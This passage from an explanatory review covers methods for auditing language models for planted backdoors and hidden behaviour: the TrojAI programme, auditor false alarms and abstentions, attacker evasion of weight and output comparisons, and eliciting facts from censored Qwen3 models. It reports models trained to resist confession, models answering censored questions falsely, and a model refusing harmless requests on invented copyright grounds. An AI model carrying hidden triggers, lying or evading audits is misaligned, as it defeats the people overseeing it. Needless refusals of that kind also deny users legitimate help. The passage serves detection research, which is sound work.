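Bulut's results show that such overlap is common when tests share evidence. Astra reviewed 31 pages a second time and gave the same verdict on every one. When it reviewed the seven wrongly flagged clean models with a brief that allowed a redirect, it flagged five of them again. Even a script that read the same pages without using a language model repeated 8 of Astra's 12 false alarms across three kinds of clean model, although it flagged only about 6% of those models overall.

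Reviewing a comparison of outputs is a better second test because it relies on different evidence. It caught seven backdoored models that the weight page missed, and the weight page caught the one that the output comparison missed. Rejecting any model that failed either test would have caught all 47 backdoored models, while rejecting only those that failed both would have caught 39. The output comparison raised only one false alarm among 160 clean models, too few to tell whether the two methods tend to flag the same clean models.

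### Auditors that give no verdict

An auditor can also abstain, declining to call a model either clean or bad. Bulut cites an experiment in which Astra could inspect the weights and run the models. It flagged 73% of the 114 models that had a backdoor edited into a few neurons. Of the 103 unedited models, it flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. Its false positive rate was therefore only 1%, but it didn't clear any model.

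Abstaining is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it makes an auditor's accuracy easy to misread. An auditor who correctly clears 10 of 100 clean models and abstains on the rest is right in every verdict, but 90 models still need to be audited. A fair report gives the shares of models flagged, cleared and left undecided, separately for clean and bad models.

The number of abstentions also depends on how researchers ask. In *Computation, not weight access*, a longer instruction stopped Astra from declining audit tasks. Scoring rules can also hide abstentions. Twenty of Bulut's reviews had no evidence page, and Astra gave a probability of exactly 50% in each. Bulut counted only answers above 50% as flags, so those uncertain answers had the same effect as clean verdicts.

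### What TrojAI learned

The most extensive attempt to measure backdoor detection was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended it to cover removing backdoors. Competing teams received example models and submitted detection software. A government server then ran the software on models the teams had never seen, which made it harder to tune a detector to the test. The results appeared on a public leaderboard.

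The testers trained 19,264 models. They began with image classifiers that misread a traffic sign when a coloured polygon appeared on it. In some of these, the trigger worked only on one kind of sign or in one part of the image. Later rounds covered language, game-playing agents and malware detection. The rounds on large language models were much smaller, and the first had 12 models for training and 12 for testing. If half of the test models were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 39% on other clean models.

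Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can appear to have a backdoor. The testers tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool, and the teams added filters to remove false alarms. Clean models also had "natural trojans", faulty shortcuts that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that much like a planted trigger. Whether flagging such a model is a mistake depends on whether the auditor is looking for sabotage or for anything exploitable.

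Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with comparable reference models, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the bad output to an input that causes it, was arguably the most successful approach, although it took far more computation. Methods that worked on images needed a lot of rework for language. No team found a sure way to remove a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model. The January 2026 report describes large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible. That judgement now looks too sweeping, because Microsoft's scanner has since done well on language models whose backdoors always produce the same output.

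### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Researchers usually keep only test models in which the planted behaviour works reliably. TrojAI's first round on large language models required every backdoor to work on more than 95% of triggered inputs, and Bulut set a similar standard. This makes it clear which models count as bad, but it excludes less reliable backdoors, which some attackers could accept. A backdoor that works 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The TrojAI researchers studied weaker backdoors separately because the signs that detectors look for might be fainter in them.

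Narrow fine-tuning can make a planted behaviour too easy to find, because it leaves much clearer traces than ordinary chat training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, models adapted to a broader specialist domain fell between the two, with weaker traces that were still partly detectable. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into test models' training data, provided the planted behaviour survives. A detection rate measured without such mixing probably overstates how often an audit would find a similar behaviour in models in general use.

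Researchers may also tune their tools on the behaviours they later use for scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 *AuditBench* models and included those 12 in the overall success rates. All 12 had received the milder training against confession, and white-box tools helped only on models with that training. Half of the 12 had learned from example conversations, and the tools made little difference on models of that type, so tuning can't fully explain where the tools helped. Bulut kept the development and test models separate, but designed the page around one kind of backdoor. The page's poor results on harmful rules that another language model proposed are therefore a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the 85%.

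None of Bulut's backdoors came from an attacker who knew about the review. Such an attacker controls the weights, and so has some control over the page Astra reads, but Bulut did not test whether this could influence Astra's verdict. Petrowitsch and colleagues did test evasion. None of their tricks defeated both output and weight comparisons, though a more determined attacker might find one that does.

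### Behaviour that nobody planted for research

Some of these doubts disappear when auditors study behaviour that a developer trained into a released model for its own reasons. Many Chinese open-weight models, for example, refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get the truth out of two Qwen3 models.

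To establish which answers were true, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 20 answers to each of 90 questions. They kept facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and that Gemini 3 Flash then verified. This gave more than 1,500 facts, which could include errors that both models share. The researchers had chosen questions that Qwen3 answered especially badly, and had tuned each technique on ten other questions.

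Across ten answers per question, the smaller Qwen3 model normally revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts. Plain text completion and a prompt filled with earlier questions and answers also worked well on Qwen3 and on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique eliminated false answers.

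In one of these results, much of the increase in honesty probably came from having a long conversation in the prompt. The earlier questions and answers were truthful, which might have encouraged the model to stay truthful, but in a control, random chat examples also made it noticeably more honest.

A technique's success on models with planted secrets did not reliably predict its success on Qwen3. Having the model write the user's turn had been one of the best techniques on models with planted secrets, but on Qwen3 it produced less honest answers than ordinary questions did. The researchers also found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped reveal the hidden facts.

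Casademunt and colleagues then tried to detect the false answers. One method was a probe trained on pairs of identical answers about unrelated subjects, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat samples. That limits false alarms in ordinary chat, but not necessarily on truthful answers about Chinese politics. The simplest method, which did very well, was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the censored models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

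*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds censored subjects without starting from a list of them. The program prefills the beginning of a list of forbidden topics, lets the model continue it, and uses each new topic to find more. The prefilled text could lead a model to invent topics, so the program has the model write six requests about each one, then sends it those requests without the prefilled text. A topic counts only if the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them.

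The first test of the program used Tulu 3 8B, whose developers had published its safety training data, so the results could be checked. The program found 83% of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse, while asking the model for a list found 77%. In this test, the improvement hardly seemed worth the extra work. But on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, the program found a range of politically sensitive topics that direct questions had missed.

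The most useful confirmation came from Perplexity, which had fine-tuned a version of the DeepSeek model to remove its censorship. With 16-bit weights, this version answered questions on all ten groups of sensitive topics that it refused when its weights were compressed to 8 bits. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals in Perplexity's public service, and an engineer there confirmed that the service was running the compressed version, while the company had tested the uncompressed one. An audit of the original 16-bit weights would have missed the problem, which Perplexity fixed by April 2025.

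This method can't distinguish refusals the developer intended from those the model picked up by accident, and it covers only refusals. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched more broadly for differences between unrelated models. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and theirs reserved some features for each model. Most of the reserved features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers used the crosscoder only to suggest candidate differences, which they then tested.

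One candidate was a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it produced more truthful answers about Tiananmen Square. To check that it wasn't a general propaganda feature, the researchers strengthened it while asking about other countries, and the model started writing about the Party anyway. They also used a separately trained map to translate the feature's direction into Llama's activations, where it had almost no effect. The feature appeared in all five crosscoders they trained with different settings or random seeds, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

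The political features were expected, because Rager's work had already described the censorship, but a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright was a surprise. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing requests for protected text, though the model mostly made the text up. These tests confirm that the feature controls the refusals. They can't show how many other differences between the two models the crosscoder missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against.
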